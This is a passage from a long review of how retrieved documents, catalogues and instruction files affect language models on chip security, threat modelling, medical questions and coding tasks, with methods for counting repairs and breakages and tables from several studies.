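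| GPT-6 Astra | 6.1 → 29.3 | 22.4 → 23.0 | 40.1 → 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.5 → 14.9 | 10.9 → 4.6 | 29.9 → 25.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 19.0 → 49.1 | 54.8 → 51.2 | 75.3 → 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.9 → 39.1 | 35.5 → 37.4 | 60.5 → 63.0 |

All nine models named weaknesses better with the catalogue, as expected, since it contains the names. Only four located flaws better, and only five repaired more of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got worse at both locating and repairing flaws, which suggests negative transfer, where retrieved text makes a model fail at a task it could do unaided.

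The share of designs in which a model reported a flaw rose for eight of the nine models. For Claude Opus 5.5 it went from 83.5% to 90.9%. Peng and colleagues also ran the models on the 270 original designs, but the published rates appear to cover only the flawed ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's 67.07%, for example, is 277 out of 413. A model that reported a flaw in every design would score 100%, so the increase might come from better detection or only from models reporting flaws more readily.

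Research on software makes the second explanation plausible. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues added cues to code, such as a note that an earlier analysis had marked it safe or vulnerable. The cues influenced all eight models, mainly by changing how willing they were to flag code, with less effect on how well they separated flawed from sound code. A list of retrieved weaknesses might have the same effect, though the experiment did not test one.

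Peng and colleagues also tested each skill separately. When the models knew that a flaw existed, adding the design's security requirements raised their score for locating it by 11.1 points on average. Then adding the correct CWE description raised it by only 0.05 points. *Security Is Relative* (2026) offers a reason, again from software. Similarity search finds known flaws that look like the code, but a vulnerable version and its repair can differ by a single character, which makes them nearly identical to a similarity search. The requirements describe what the code should do, so the model can check the code against them. An engineer with limited time may therefore gain more from writing down what a design must protect than from connecting a catalogue to the model.

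### False alarms on clean designs

*LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (Santana, Gyaase and Zheng, 2026) tested Microsoft Copilot on 32 small Verilog modules, 27 with a flaw and five without, and reported what happened to the clean ones. Copilot first classified each module by type, and a table linked that type to a few of nine common weaknesses. Copilot then received a guide to each candidate weakness, with typical causes and a checklist. It wrote tests, ran them in simulation and repaired the module if any test failed.

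Copilot reported at least one vulnerability in all five clean modules. It often recommended locks, write-once protection or privilege checks that the module did not need, and counted their absence as a flaw. Santana and colleagues had not told Copilot what the modules were for, so it had no information about which protections were unnecessary. They did not run Copilot without the guides, so the study does not measure how many of the false alarms the guides caused, but checklists of missing protections probably encourage this kind of error.

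Simulation revealed some of the mistakes. Three of the five clean modules passed all the generated tests, and the other two failed because the tests treated intended behaviour as a fault. Santana and colleagues report an 84% success rate (27 of 32 modules), which counts the three that passed as successes even though Copilot had wrongly reported flaws in them.

Narrowing the list of weaknesses can also cause a model to miss a flaw. Copilot misclassified one cryptographic module, so it never received the guide to the flaw in that module. It repaired other things and left the flaw in place.

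Detection tools have similar problems on larger software projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that specialised tools, with or without language models, typically either missed almost every flaw or raised an overwhelming number of false alarms. General-purpose agents gave fewer warnings, but some of those were also false.

Models may do better at filtering another tool's warnings. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes LASHED, in which a conventional program flags rule violations in a chip design and a language model compares them with the CWE entries to discard false ones. For software, *ZeroFalse* (2025) reports that giving a model more context about each warning and a structured way to reason was critical for removing false alarms, especially on complex real code. In both systems the model starts from a warning about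 a specific piece of code, which is easier to confirm or reject than a general description of a weakness.

### ThreatLens: asking the engineer first

Copilot went wrong partly because it lacked information that an engineer could have supplied. Saha, Al Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *ThreatLens*, built a system that asks for it. One part deals with attacks on the chip itself and its supply chain, such as cloning and reverse engineering:

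1. The system searches a collection of academic papers for information on each threat in a fixed list.
2. A chatbot asks the engineer prepared questions about how the design works, where customers will use it, what the supply-chain risks are and what the team assumes about security.
3. GPT-4o considers each threat separately, using the engineer's answers and the retrieved text, and keeps the ones that seem relevant.
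4. The chatbot asks further questions, dropping any that earlier answers have made pointless, and the model revises the list until no questions remain.
5. The chatbot asks about test equipment, tools, budget and time. The model then writes a test plan that gives an objective, method, expected result, pass criteria and tool for each test.

The other part of ThreatLens covers hardware flaws that software could exploit. It finds the registers and instructions in the chip's specification, looks each one up in the processor's instruction set manual, and extracts security policies, which are rules the hardware must enforce. The same test planner then uses these policies.

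The evaluation is limited. Saha and colleagues ran the system on NEORV32, a small open-source chip design with a RISC-V processor, and it produced 854 policies, of which they discuss two. One requires the processor to raise a fault when a program tries to read protected memory, and the other an error when a program tries to access a control register that does not exist. Other researchers had found real RISC-V designs that broke each rule, so both are worth testing. The paper does not report how many of the other 852 matter for this chip or how many important ones are missing. At five minutes each, checking them all would take an engineer about 71 hours. The paper also gives no results for the first part of the system, the questions and filtering.

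Saha and colleagues acknowledge that ThreatLens does not first identify a design's assets, the things the design must protect, which leads to redundant questions. *SV-LLM* (Saha, Tarek and colleagues, 2025) adds an agent for that step. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a later case study from the same university, shows how to word a finding that depends on context. Its automated workflow flagged one module of an open-source AI accelerator as possibly accepting requests without checking privileges. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests to other parts of the chip. The researchers concluded only that the module has no check of its own; whether that makes a product vulnerable depends on what the rest of the chip blocks.

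### Threat models written from design documents

Outside chip design, Elsharef and colleagues ran one of the first tests of retrieval for threat modelling, using Llama 2, a small open-weight model family from 2023, and 12 design documents of three to more than sixty pages. The system searched the documents to answer questions about the design. For questions about threats, it extracted keywords from the document and used them to collect between 1,000 and 36,000 entries per document from the US National Vulnerability Database.

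Two people judged the answers to 72 questions, and over 75% of the answers met their expectations. Nobody compared the answers with a complete list of threats, so this figure measures satisfaction with individual answers. Answers with retrieval averaged 74 words, compared with 253 without it, and were usually more specific. The answers sometimes stated that the documents did not contain the information, but they could also include made-up details. In one case, the model expanded the abbreviation for a "transport key" as "trust anchor" and explained how trust anchors protect the system. An engineer who did not know the term could easily have believed the explanation.

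Batista (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, a master's thesis from Porto, compared prompts for STRIDE GPT, an open-source tool that drafts a threat model from a description of an application. The test case was one web application from a Portuguese engineering institute, for which Batista had written a reference threat model. She tried the tool's own prompt, a prompt that made the model analyse the application step by step, a prompt with six examples of overly generic threats to avoid, and a combination of the last two. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each result from 1 to 5 against the reference. These were the best results in each category:

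| Category | Best model and prompt | Score | Same model, tool's own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Gemini 2.5 Pro, generic examples | 4.37 | 3.77 |
| Tampering | GPT-4.5, combination | 3.44 | 3.15 |
| Repudiation | Gemini 2.5 Pro, combination | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| Information disclosure | Gemini 2.5 Pro, step by step | 3.72 | 3.08 |
| Denial of service | GPT-4.5, generic examples | 3.56 | 3.30 |
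| Elevation of privilege | Gemini 2.5 Pro, combination | 3.44 | 2.80 |

No prompt was best in every category, and none matched the reference in all six. The generic examples helped with spoofing, where the models had tended to suggest ordinary phishing, but lowered GPT-4.5's score for tampering from 3.15 to 2.63. Each score is an average of only three runs, which often differed by several tenths of a point. The scoring also penalised threats that were not in Batista's reference, even if they were real, and the judge was one of the three models being tested.

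Plausibility was high for every model, prompt and category, even for the combination with the lowest overall score (1.94), so a reader who asks only whether a threat sounds reasonable would accept nearly all of them. The tool's own prompt may add to the problem by asking for three or four threats in each category "if applicable", which encourages a model to fill the quota.

*ThreatForest* (2026) generates threat models from a code repository and guards against invented threats in three ways. It bases its analysis on evidence from the repository, rejects any output that mentions a component that does not exist, and asks a human expert to flag false positives. The first two can catch a threat to a nonexistent database, but a threat to a real component may still not apply, so the system relies heavily on the expert to catch such errors.

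### Who can check the list

Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling and has written books on it, doubts that chatbots will soon do it well. In Shostack + Friends' *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, he argues that the training data are poor and that human intuition may rest on patterns that a language model does not pick up. He also worries that a model's confident tone persuades readers while its tedious text makes them stop reading closely, and judging that text takes some of the skill the tool was supposed to replace.

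Shostack + Friends' *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI* reports that a student on one of Shostack's courses gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats in one run and 44 in another. Some students received more than 50 pages, which nobody wanted to review. One participant said of a model's output, "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!"

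Newer models have not changed his view. In May 2026, in Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, he criticised a threat model that Claude wrote for a short program, calling it "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". Its list of assets mixed things to protect with attack methods and the results of attacks, so a team would find it hard to act on. He did not dispute the five specific coding faults that Claude also listed. These are one expert's observations, and he sells courses in the skill he says people need, but they fit Batista's finding that weak threat models still score well for plausibility.

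Shostack also makes the best case for using such tools. Many teams do no threat modelling, or leave it to people without training, and he accepts that a language model might make their products safer. For a team with no threat model, even a list with many false entries could reveal a problem that nobody had considered. That benefit disappears if the team spends its time on the false entries or takes the list as proof that it has finished. A team that would otherwise have asked an expert would also be worse off using the tool instead.

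None of these studies compared teams that had a model's list with teams that didn't. After a pilot with 41 master's students, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) proposed a related experiment to test whether a diagram of the system, a model's advice or both would help people decide which threats are real.

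## Measuring whether retrieved text helped

Retrieved text can help a model with some tasks and hurt it on others in the same test, and an average score shows only the net effect. A team can see both effects by running the same tasks with and without retrieval and comparing the results task by task.

### Counting repairs and breakages

The runs with and without retrieval must use the same model, instructions, solved examples and marking, so that only the retrieved text differs. A repair is a task that fails without retrieval and passes with it, and a breakage is the reverse.

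In an invented example, a team has 200 engineering tasks, and its model solves 120 of them without retrieval. Retrieval repairs 24 failures and breaks 15 passes:

| | Passes with retrieval | Fails with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes without retrieval | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| Fails without retrieval | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 129 | 71 | 200 |

net gain = (repairs − breakages) ÷ all tasks = (24 − 15) ÷ 200 = 4.5 points

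negative transfer rate = breakages ÷ tasks passed without retrieval = 15 ÷ 120 = 12.5%

Retrieved text raises the score from 60% to 64.5%. With it, the model solves 24 tasks that it failed before, but fails 15 of the 120 that it could solve unaided. Fixing nine tasks and breaking none would give the same score. If a simulation catches every faulty circuit, the team can run the model with and without the retrieved text and keep whichever circuit passes, which solves 144 of the 200 tasks. If nobody checks the answers, the 15 new errors go unnoticed.

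Some researchers divide breakages by the total number of tasks, which would give 7.5% here, so rates from different papers may not be comparable. Reporting the raw counts avoids the problem. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) reports that a new way of choosing passages improved the search results for 1,952 of 7,405 questions, worsened them for 192 and left them unchanged for 5,261. Those counts cover only whether the search found all the supporting passages, and a model could still answer wrongly with all of them in its prompt.

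### Could the difference be luck?

Only the tasks whose result changed are evidence for or against retrieval, and the invented example has 39 of them. If retrieval had no real effect, each change would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For 24 against 15, in either direction, the probability is about 20%, so the team can't yet conclude that retrieval helped.

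*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) applies the same test to six commercial models. Retrieval significantly improved GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 mini's small gain could have been due to chance.

A team can estimate beforehand how large a lead its test could detect:

smallest significant lead ≈ 1.96 × √(share of tasks that change ÷ number of tasks)

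*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) gives figures that fit this formula. When a quarter of the results change, the smallest detectable lead is 9.4 points with 108 questions, 5.5 with 322 and 2.2 with 1,985. For the invented team it is about 6 points. A test would miss a true lead of that size about half the time, so a cautious team would use more tasks than the formula suggests.

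Randomness in the model's output also changes results. A model that solves a task on half its attempts will pass one run and fail the next a quarter of the time, even with identical prompts. Running the tasks twice without retrieval shows how many results change for this reason alone. Making several attempts at each task also helps.

A breakage may also have nothing to do with the content of the retrieved passage. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal-health assistant, audits each pair of answers. If the answer with retrieval is worse in some respect but the records do not show that a passage caused the difference, the effect is labelled unassessable instead of negative. An engineering team could do the same for its breakages, which are usually few enough to examine by hand.

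### A comparison that changed two things

The largest reported gains from retrieval in chip design come from a comparison that did not hold everything else constant. Ibnat, Calzada and colleagues (2025), in *DeepV*, built a system that searches 20,392 working Verilog modules for designs similar to the one requested and adds up to five of them to the prompt. They tested it on the 156 tasks of VerilogEval. The table shows the share of single attempts that compiled and the share that also behaved correctly:

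| Model | Compiled, without → with DeepV | Correct, without → with DeepV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 73.7% → 99.4% | 60.9% → 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% → 99.4% | 66.0% → 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% → 91.7% | 53.2% → 71.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% → 98.1% | 61.0% → 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% → 97.9% | 59.0% → 67.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 29.6% → 37.9% | 14.2% → 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.3% → 36.1% | 7.1% → 22.6% |

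For the baseline, Ibnat and colleagues switched off retrieval but also used a less detailed prompt. The full DeepV prompt tells the model to act as an expert Verilog engineer and lists rules, such as writing complete code in the 2005 version of the language and never placing one module inside another. These rules could account for much of the improvement in how often the code compiles.

With retrieved text, the share of GPT-5 Chat's code that compiled rose by almost 26 points and the share that was correct rose by 16. Among the circuits that compiled, the share that worked fell from 83% to 77%, perhaps because the additional ones were for harder tasks. These figures suggest that the gain came mainly from more code compiling, which does not require knowledge of a similar design. For Mistral-7B, however, the share of compiled circuits that worked rose from 28% to 63%.

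A third run, with the full prompt and no retrieved modules, would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of retrieval. This matters because, in Collini and colleagues' tests, a structured prompt alone often helped commercial models about as much as solved examples did.

### Counting breakages in Verilog

In *VeriGRAG*, Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2027) counted how many answers two kinds of retrieval repaired and how many they broke. Plain text retrieval adds similar code to the prompt. Their own method, VeriGRAG, converts each stored circuit into a graph of its parts and connections. A trained network turns the graph into numbers that the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, processes alongside the words of the prompt. The model therefore receives information about a similar circuit's structure but never its code.

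One experiment compared no retrieval, plain text retrieval and VeriGRAG on 299 tasks at three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token). At every temperature, VeriGRAG led to fewer failures than plain text retrieval on tasks the model had solved without retrieval, and it had a larger net gain in tasks solved.

VeriGRAG's advantage over text retrieval in overall pass rates is modest. On the 143 tasks whose descriptions a model had written, VeriGRAG passed 79.4% of single attempts and text retrieval passed 77.2%. On the 156 tasks with human-written descriptions, the figures were 56.4% and 53.8%. The combined difference is about seven tasks in 299. Both sets come from the same collection of roughly 150 exercises, so many tasks appear twice in different words, and the test provides less evidence than 299 separate tasks would. To count repairs and breakages, the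 team made only one attempt per task at each temperature, so some of the changes must be random.

A further test used 50 designs in which the retrieved material conflicted with the request. Each task asked the model to change one part of a circuit and keep the rest the same, and the retrieved material was the original circuit. With plain text retrieval, the model often kept details that the request had made obsolete. VeriGRAG caused far fewer breakages at all three temperatures.

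This is a realistic hazard, because engineers usually modify existing designs and a search for similar code will find the old version first. But Zhao and colleagues were testing their own method on a problem they had named as a weakness of text retrieval. A low number of breakages could mean that VeriGRAG helps the model use the old design selectively, or that the numbers it supplies contain too little detail to copy. A method that ignored the old design would also break nothing in this test, but it would not make any repairs.

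For the leading models of 2026, the closest published comparison seems to be the chip-security test by Peng and colleagues. They report average scores with and without a catalogue of weaknesses, but not how many tasks models solved only with the catalogue or only without it.

### Small gains on ten medical tests

The broadest recent comparison with and without retrieval comes from medicine. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, June 2026) tested five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion weights on ten sets of questions. It used four search methods (two based on keywords, one on embeddings, and one that combined keyword and embedding rankings) and four collections: research abstracts from PubMed, medical textbooks, and two sets of questions and answers from the public web. Each prompt with retrieval contained five documents.

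Seven of the question sets needed written answers. The researchers scored these mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The other three sets were multiple choice. These results are averages over the four search methods:

| Model | BioASQ written answers, none → PubMed | Multiple choice, no retrieval | Multiple choice, range over four collections |
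|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.65 → 27.43 | 82.8% | 77.3% to 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.93 → 28.98 | 86.4% | 82.3% to 86.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.55 → 26.55 | 75.7% | 68.6% to 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.95 → 23.93 | 83.3% | 79.7% to 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.22 → 24.52 | 85.6% | 84.0% to 84.9% |

BioASQ was the one clear success. Its questions are about published research, and the collection included PubMed abstracts, so the search could find the literature behind the answers. Averaged over all seven written sets, no model gained more than 1.18 points from any collection.

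Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the gains as typically within one or two points, which is true of the written answers but overstates the multiple-choice results. On the multiple-choice questions, only two of the 20 combinations of model and collection beat the model's score without retrieval, by 0.5 and 0.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost between 1.9 and 5.5 points, and Mistral-7B between 3.4 and 7.1.

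These results seem to contradict Xiong and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that retrieval raised accuracy on medical questions by up to 18%, but both could be right for the models and questions each team tested. The 18% was the best case among 41 combinations of collection, search method and model, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues emphasise the typical case. The earlier study also used older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which probably knew less medicine.

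### Did the models fail to use the evidence?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is the models' limited ability to use retrieved evidence, but acknowledge that they did not measure this directly. Their main results also fit several other explanations. The models may already have known most of the multiple-choice answers. The collections may not have contained the answers to some questions, such as those that patients had posted on Reddit. ROUGE-L rewards matching words, so a correct answer in different words can score poorly. Part of the BioASQ gain could therefore come from wording, because a model with the source literature in its prompt can reuse phrases from it.

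A smaller test gives better evidence. The researchers chose 100 research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, for which a model acting as judge had decided that every search method had found enough information. They then tried the same questions with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. These are the results with BM25:

| Model | No retrieval | Sufficient documents | Sufficient documents and 20 unrelated ones |
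|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

BM25 returns the same documents whichever model answers, so the differences between the rows in the third column come from the models. With the same sufficient documents, Llama-3.1-70B gained 25 points and Qwen2.5-72B gained nothing. This supports the explanation that the Qwen models use evidence poorly. That explanation fits the Llama models less well, because they used sufficient documents well but still gained little or nothing on most of the ten test sets. For them, it is more likely that the search often found too little information or found answers they already knew.

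With only 100 questions, a change of a few points may be due to chance. The judge could also have been wrong about which documents were sufficient. The researchers did not test any leading commercial model.

### What the model could already do

The better a model is without retrieval, the more passes it has to lose and the fewer failures there are to repair:

net gain = repair rate × share failing without retrieval − negative transfer rate × share passing without retrieval

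In the invented example, retrieval repaired 24 of 80 failures, a repair rate of 30%. The net gain is 30% × 40% − 12.5% × 60%, or 4.5 points. If the model had solved 83% of the tasks unaided, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B on the medical multiple-choice questions, the same two rates would give a loss of 5.3 points. At these rates, retrieval breaks even when the model solves about 71% of the tasks unaided. A team that upgrades to a stronger model should therefore repeat the comparison, since retrieval that helped the old model may hurt the new one. The rates may also change, because a stronger model may be better at using documents.

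In *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024) measured how good a search has to be before it helps. They started with prompts that contained all the documents needed for an answer, then gradually replaced these with passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. They tested Llama 2 13B (or its programming version), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

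On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, retrieval helped the models once it supplied 20% to 40% of the needed documents. On TriviaQA, which asks about well-known facts, it had to supply 80% to 100% of them. *CUE-R* (2026) reports a similarly large benefit on HotpotQA for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which answered 22% of 200 questions correctly without retrieval and 58% with it.

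Questions about private designs and recent revisions of standards are more like HotpotQA in this respect, while general questions about a popular programming language are more like TriviaQA.

Further training on a field can also change the effect of retrieval. *ChipLingo* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B given extra training on chip-design tools. Adding correct passages to the prompt raised the model's score by 7.3 points before this training but lowered it by 5.5 points afterwards. Greater knowledge of the field would explain a smaller gain but not a loss, so the training probably weakened the model's ability to use passages. Training it to answer with passages in the prompt turned the loss back into a gain of 5.1 points, from 59.7% to 64.8%.

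### Correct documents that still cause failures

Zhao, Shao and colleagues found that models failed some tasks they could solve without documents, even when the prompt contained every document needed. These tasks made up 2.4% to 6.9% of all question-answering tasks and 3.0% to 12.6% of programming tasks, depending on the model and test set. Because these are shares of all tasks, the negative transfer rates would be higher.

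In one case, a model had to say when IISc, an Indian research institute, got its current name. The correct passage mentioned both 1909, when the founders named it, and 1958, when it gained university status. The model answered 1909 without the passage and 1958 with it. In another case, a model had to write code that finds the date seven days ago. Given the documentation for the right functions, it used them without loading their library, so the code failed. Without the documentation, it wrote a working program.

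The second case helps explain why documents improved code less than answers to questions. Answering a question about the name of a Russian fur hat takes one word from the passage, while a program needs several functions in the right order with the right settings, and the documentation describes each function separately. Providing all the useful documents instead of none improved results by up to 60 points for questions and by roughly 10 to 20 points for code. The code tests used popular libraries that the models already knew, so the gain could be greater for a company's private library.

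The type of document also matters. *Repairing Tool Calls Using Post-tool Execution Reflection and RAG* (2025) covers models that correct their own failed commands for kubectl, a tool for managing groups of servers. Adding the official manual pages lowered the pass rate of three of the five models tested. Troubleshooting posts from a question-and-answer site gave the best results for three of the five. The posts may have helped more because they discuss specific failures, while manual pages describe what commands do when they work.

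### Near-misses and the amount of text

In the experiment by Zhao, Shao and colleagues, when the prompt contained only near-misses, none of the three models did better with retrieval than without it on any of the six test sets.

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes 2024 experiments in which near-misses lowered the quality of answers but random passages did not. It also confirms an earlier finding that irrelevant passages mislead models more when they come from strong search methods than from weak ones. A good search finds the most similar text, so when the collection lacks the answer, it returns the passages that look most like one. A team should therefore test with some questions that its documents cannot answer. Otherwise, a better search engine might improve the test results even though it causes more errors on such questions.

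In the medical test, accuracy with 20 unrelated documents fell below the level without retrieval for all five models, which seems to contradict the finding that random passages are harmless. The amount of text could be the reason, since 20 extra documents are several times as much text as the five in the ordinary prompts, and small models may struggle to find the useful documents. The study cannot separate the effects of length and content because it changed both at once.

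Adding more relevant text also stops helping at some point. For question answering, Zhao, Shao and colleagues found that five to ten documents worked best on all their test sets. For code, the best number ranged from one to more than 16, depending on the model and the task, with no clear pattern. On medical multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B got steadily worse beyond three documents, while Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more. The number of documents is therefore worth testing on each model, like the number of solved examples.

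Solved examples add text too. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.89% of the medical multiple-choice questions correctly with one solved example and 10.06% with ten. The second score is well below chance, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. A drop like this would appear as many breakages, but the prompt's size or layout would have caused them, not the facts in it.

### Instruction files for coding agents

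Software teams have begun to write standing instructions for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs on their own. The instructions describe the project, its conventions and its tools in a file usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software puts the file in the prompt for every task, without a search that could return the wrong passage.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files with four coding agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-Coder-30B. They used 300 tasks from popular software projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files. Each task came from a real change to the software, and an agent succeeded if its code passed the tests.

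Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the developer-written files did significantly better than the model-written ones.

The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned the Python package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. They also ran more tests and opened more files, which explains the extra cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent could not learn from the project's existing documentation, such as an unusual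 convention.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared no file, the full file in every prompt, and a set of topic pages that the agent could open when needed. There were 17 tasks from three projects, with three attempts at each:

| Agent | No file | Full file | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

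The differences are too small to draw conclusions from. Khatri calculates that the test would have detected even a true 30-point gain only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point gain would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same tasks would add little, because most either always passed or always failed.

Khatri's examination of the failures is more informative. In several, the agent's code failed only one to four tests, and never for lack of a fact that the file could have supplied. One task required software that renews its login before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after a login fails. General guidance about a project would not fix such a mistake, though a file that stated the requirement might.

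The files changed how the agents worked. One project's file includes a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt on average instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. With only five tasks, these reductions are uncertain, but an average success rate would not have shown them.

Other results on instruction files are mixed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises separate studies in which such files improved success, reduced running time or made no measurable difference. It also describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices, even though the project's code contradicted it.

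## How models respond to plausible but wrong context

An outdated instruction file can mislead an agent even if every sentence in it was once correct. A search can also mislead it by returning a clause from the wrong release. The model's answer depends on what is wrong with the passage and what else is in the prompt.

### Four ways a passage can be wrong

A false passage is about the right subject but states a wrong fact. For example, RFC 1534, an Internet standard about DHCP, the protocol that gives devices their network addresses, says that DHCP's message-type option is number 51, but the correct number is 53. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a sample of the web text used to train models for 2,321 officially confirmed errors in Internet standards and found that 60 still appeared. The published standard also keeps the error, because the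 correction appears in a separate list, so an engineer who checks the model's answer against the standard will find the same wrong number.

An out-of-scope passage is accurate but describes a different release, part, time or place from the one being asked about. Dong and colleagues give the example of a question about the starting value of a message counter in the 4G security standard. A 2009 change request corrected that value, but a search by text similarity returned the clause from before the correction.

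A passage can be incomplete because it leaves out a condition. *DoGBench* (2026) tests AI agents on writing software documentation. One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when it installs or upgrades a program. That is true only of new installations, because programs installed with Helm 3 keep the older method unless the user switches. The agent gave the exception further down the page, but a program that cuts the page into passages could easily separate the two statements. Of the agents' submissions, 6.1% contained invented content and 36.6% contained technical inaccuracies, and many of those presented a narrow behaviour as a general one.

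A contradicted passage disagrees with another passage in the same collection. For example, the Italian text of the EU directive on hazardous substances in electrical equipment originally exempted only "industrial" large-scale fixed installations, and a later correction removed that word. A search for the exemption may return both versions. People can also plant misleading documents, which can have any of these faults.

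Controlled tests cover false, out-of-scope and contradicted passages. Incomplete passages have received much less attention, though they may be the hardest to notice because nothing in them shows that a condition is missing.

### False documents in 2024

According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that models readily accepted a passage that contradicted their stored knowledge when it was coherent and convincing. Researchers had at first thought that models mostly ignored such passages. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to keep to their stored knowledge, but Xie and colleagues showed that the crude swaps were responsible for that result.

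*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models replace their own correct answer with a wrong one from a document, using 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the answer, which the researchers changed by small or large amounts. When a model was right on its own and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. Both models used the document about 90% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, so Claude Opus was not simply ignoring documents.

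Large errors misled the models less often than small ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of one drug as 20 mg (the reference answer was 30 mg). It answered 45 mg when the document listed 45 mg, but 20 mg when the document listed 300 mg. Errors in technical documents are usually believable, such as 51 for 53.

Models also followed the document less often when they had given their own answer a high probability, though the effect was modest. Each ten-point rise in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

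When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each prompt, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%. But the extra text lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3% when one of the documents was correct.

### The same wrong answer from two kinds of passage

The documents in that test were always false. An engineer's search is probably more likely to return a true passage about something else. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, October 2026) directly compares the effects of such out-of-scope passages with those of false ones.

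Each of its 959 questions asks for a fact about a particular time, a particular place, or one of several things with the same name. For example, one question asks for the basic minimum wage in Nebraska on January 1, 1997. It comes with three passages, each a single statement:

- Correct passage: on January 1, 1997, the wage was $4.25.
- False passage: on January 1, 1997, the wage was $5.15.
- Out-of-scope passage: on January 1, 1998, the wage was $5.15, which is true.

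The false and out-of-scope passages support the same wrong answer, called the lure, so any difference between their effects must come from the passages and not from the question or the answer. The model chooses among the correct answer, the lure, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information".

The questions came from US wage records and two existing question sets. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 screened them, and a person reviewed every item that either model flagged. Human annotators later audited 150 items and found one faulty.

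Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers switched off the reasoning mode of the three Qwen3 models. Each model answered every question without passages, with each passage alone, and with the correct passage before or after a misleading one.

The main measure is the lure rate:

lure rate = answers that switched to the lure ÷ questions answered correctly without a passage

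For example, Qwen3-8B answered 388 questions correctly without a passage. The out-of-scope passage alone switched 71 of those answers to the lure (18.3%), and the false passage alone switched 247 (63.7%). These are the lure rates for all six models:

| Model | Out-of-scope passage alone | False passage alone | Correct passage, then false | False passage, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 63.7% | 1.0% | 28.4% |
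| Qwen3-14B | 17.4% | 70.9% | 0.4% | 51.5% |
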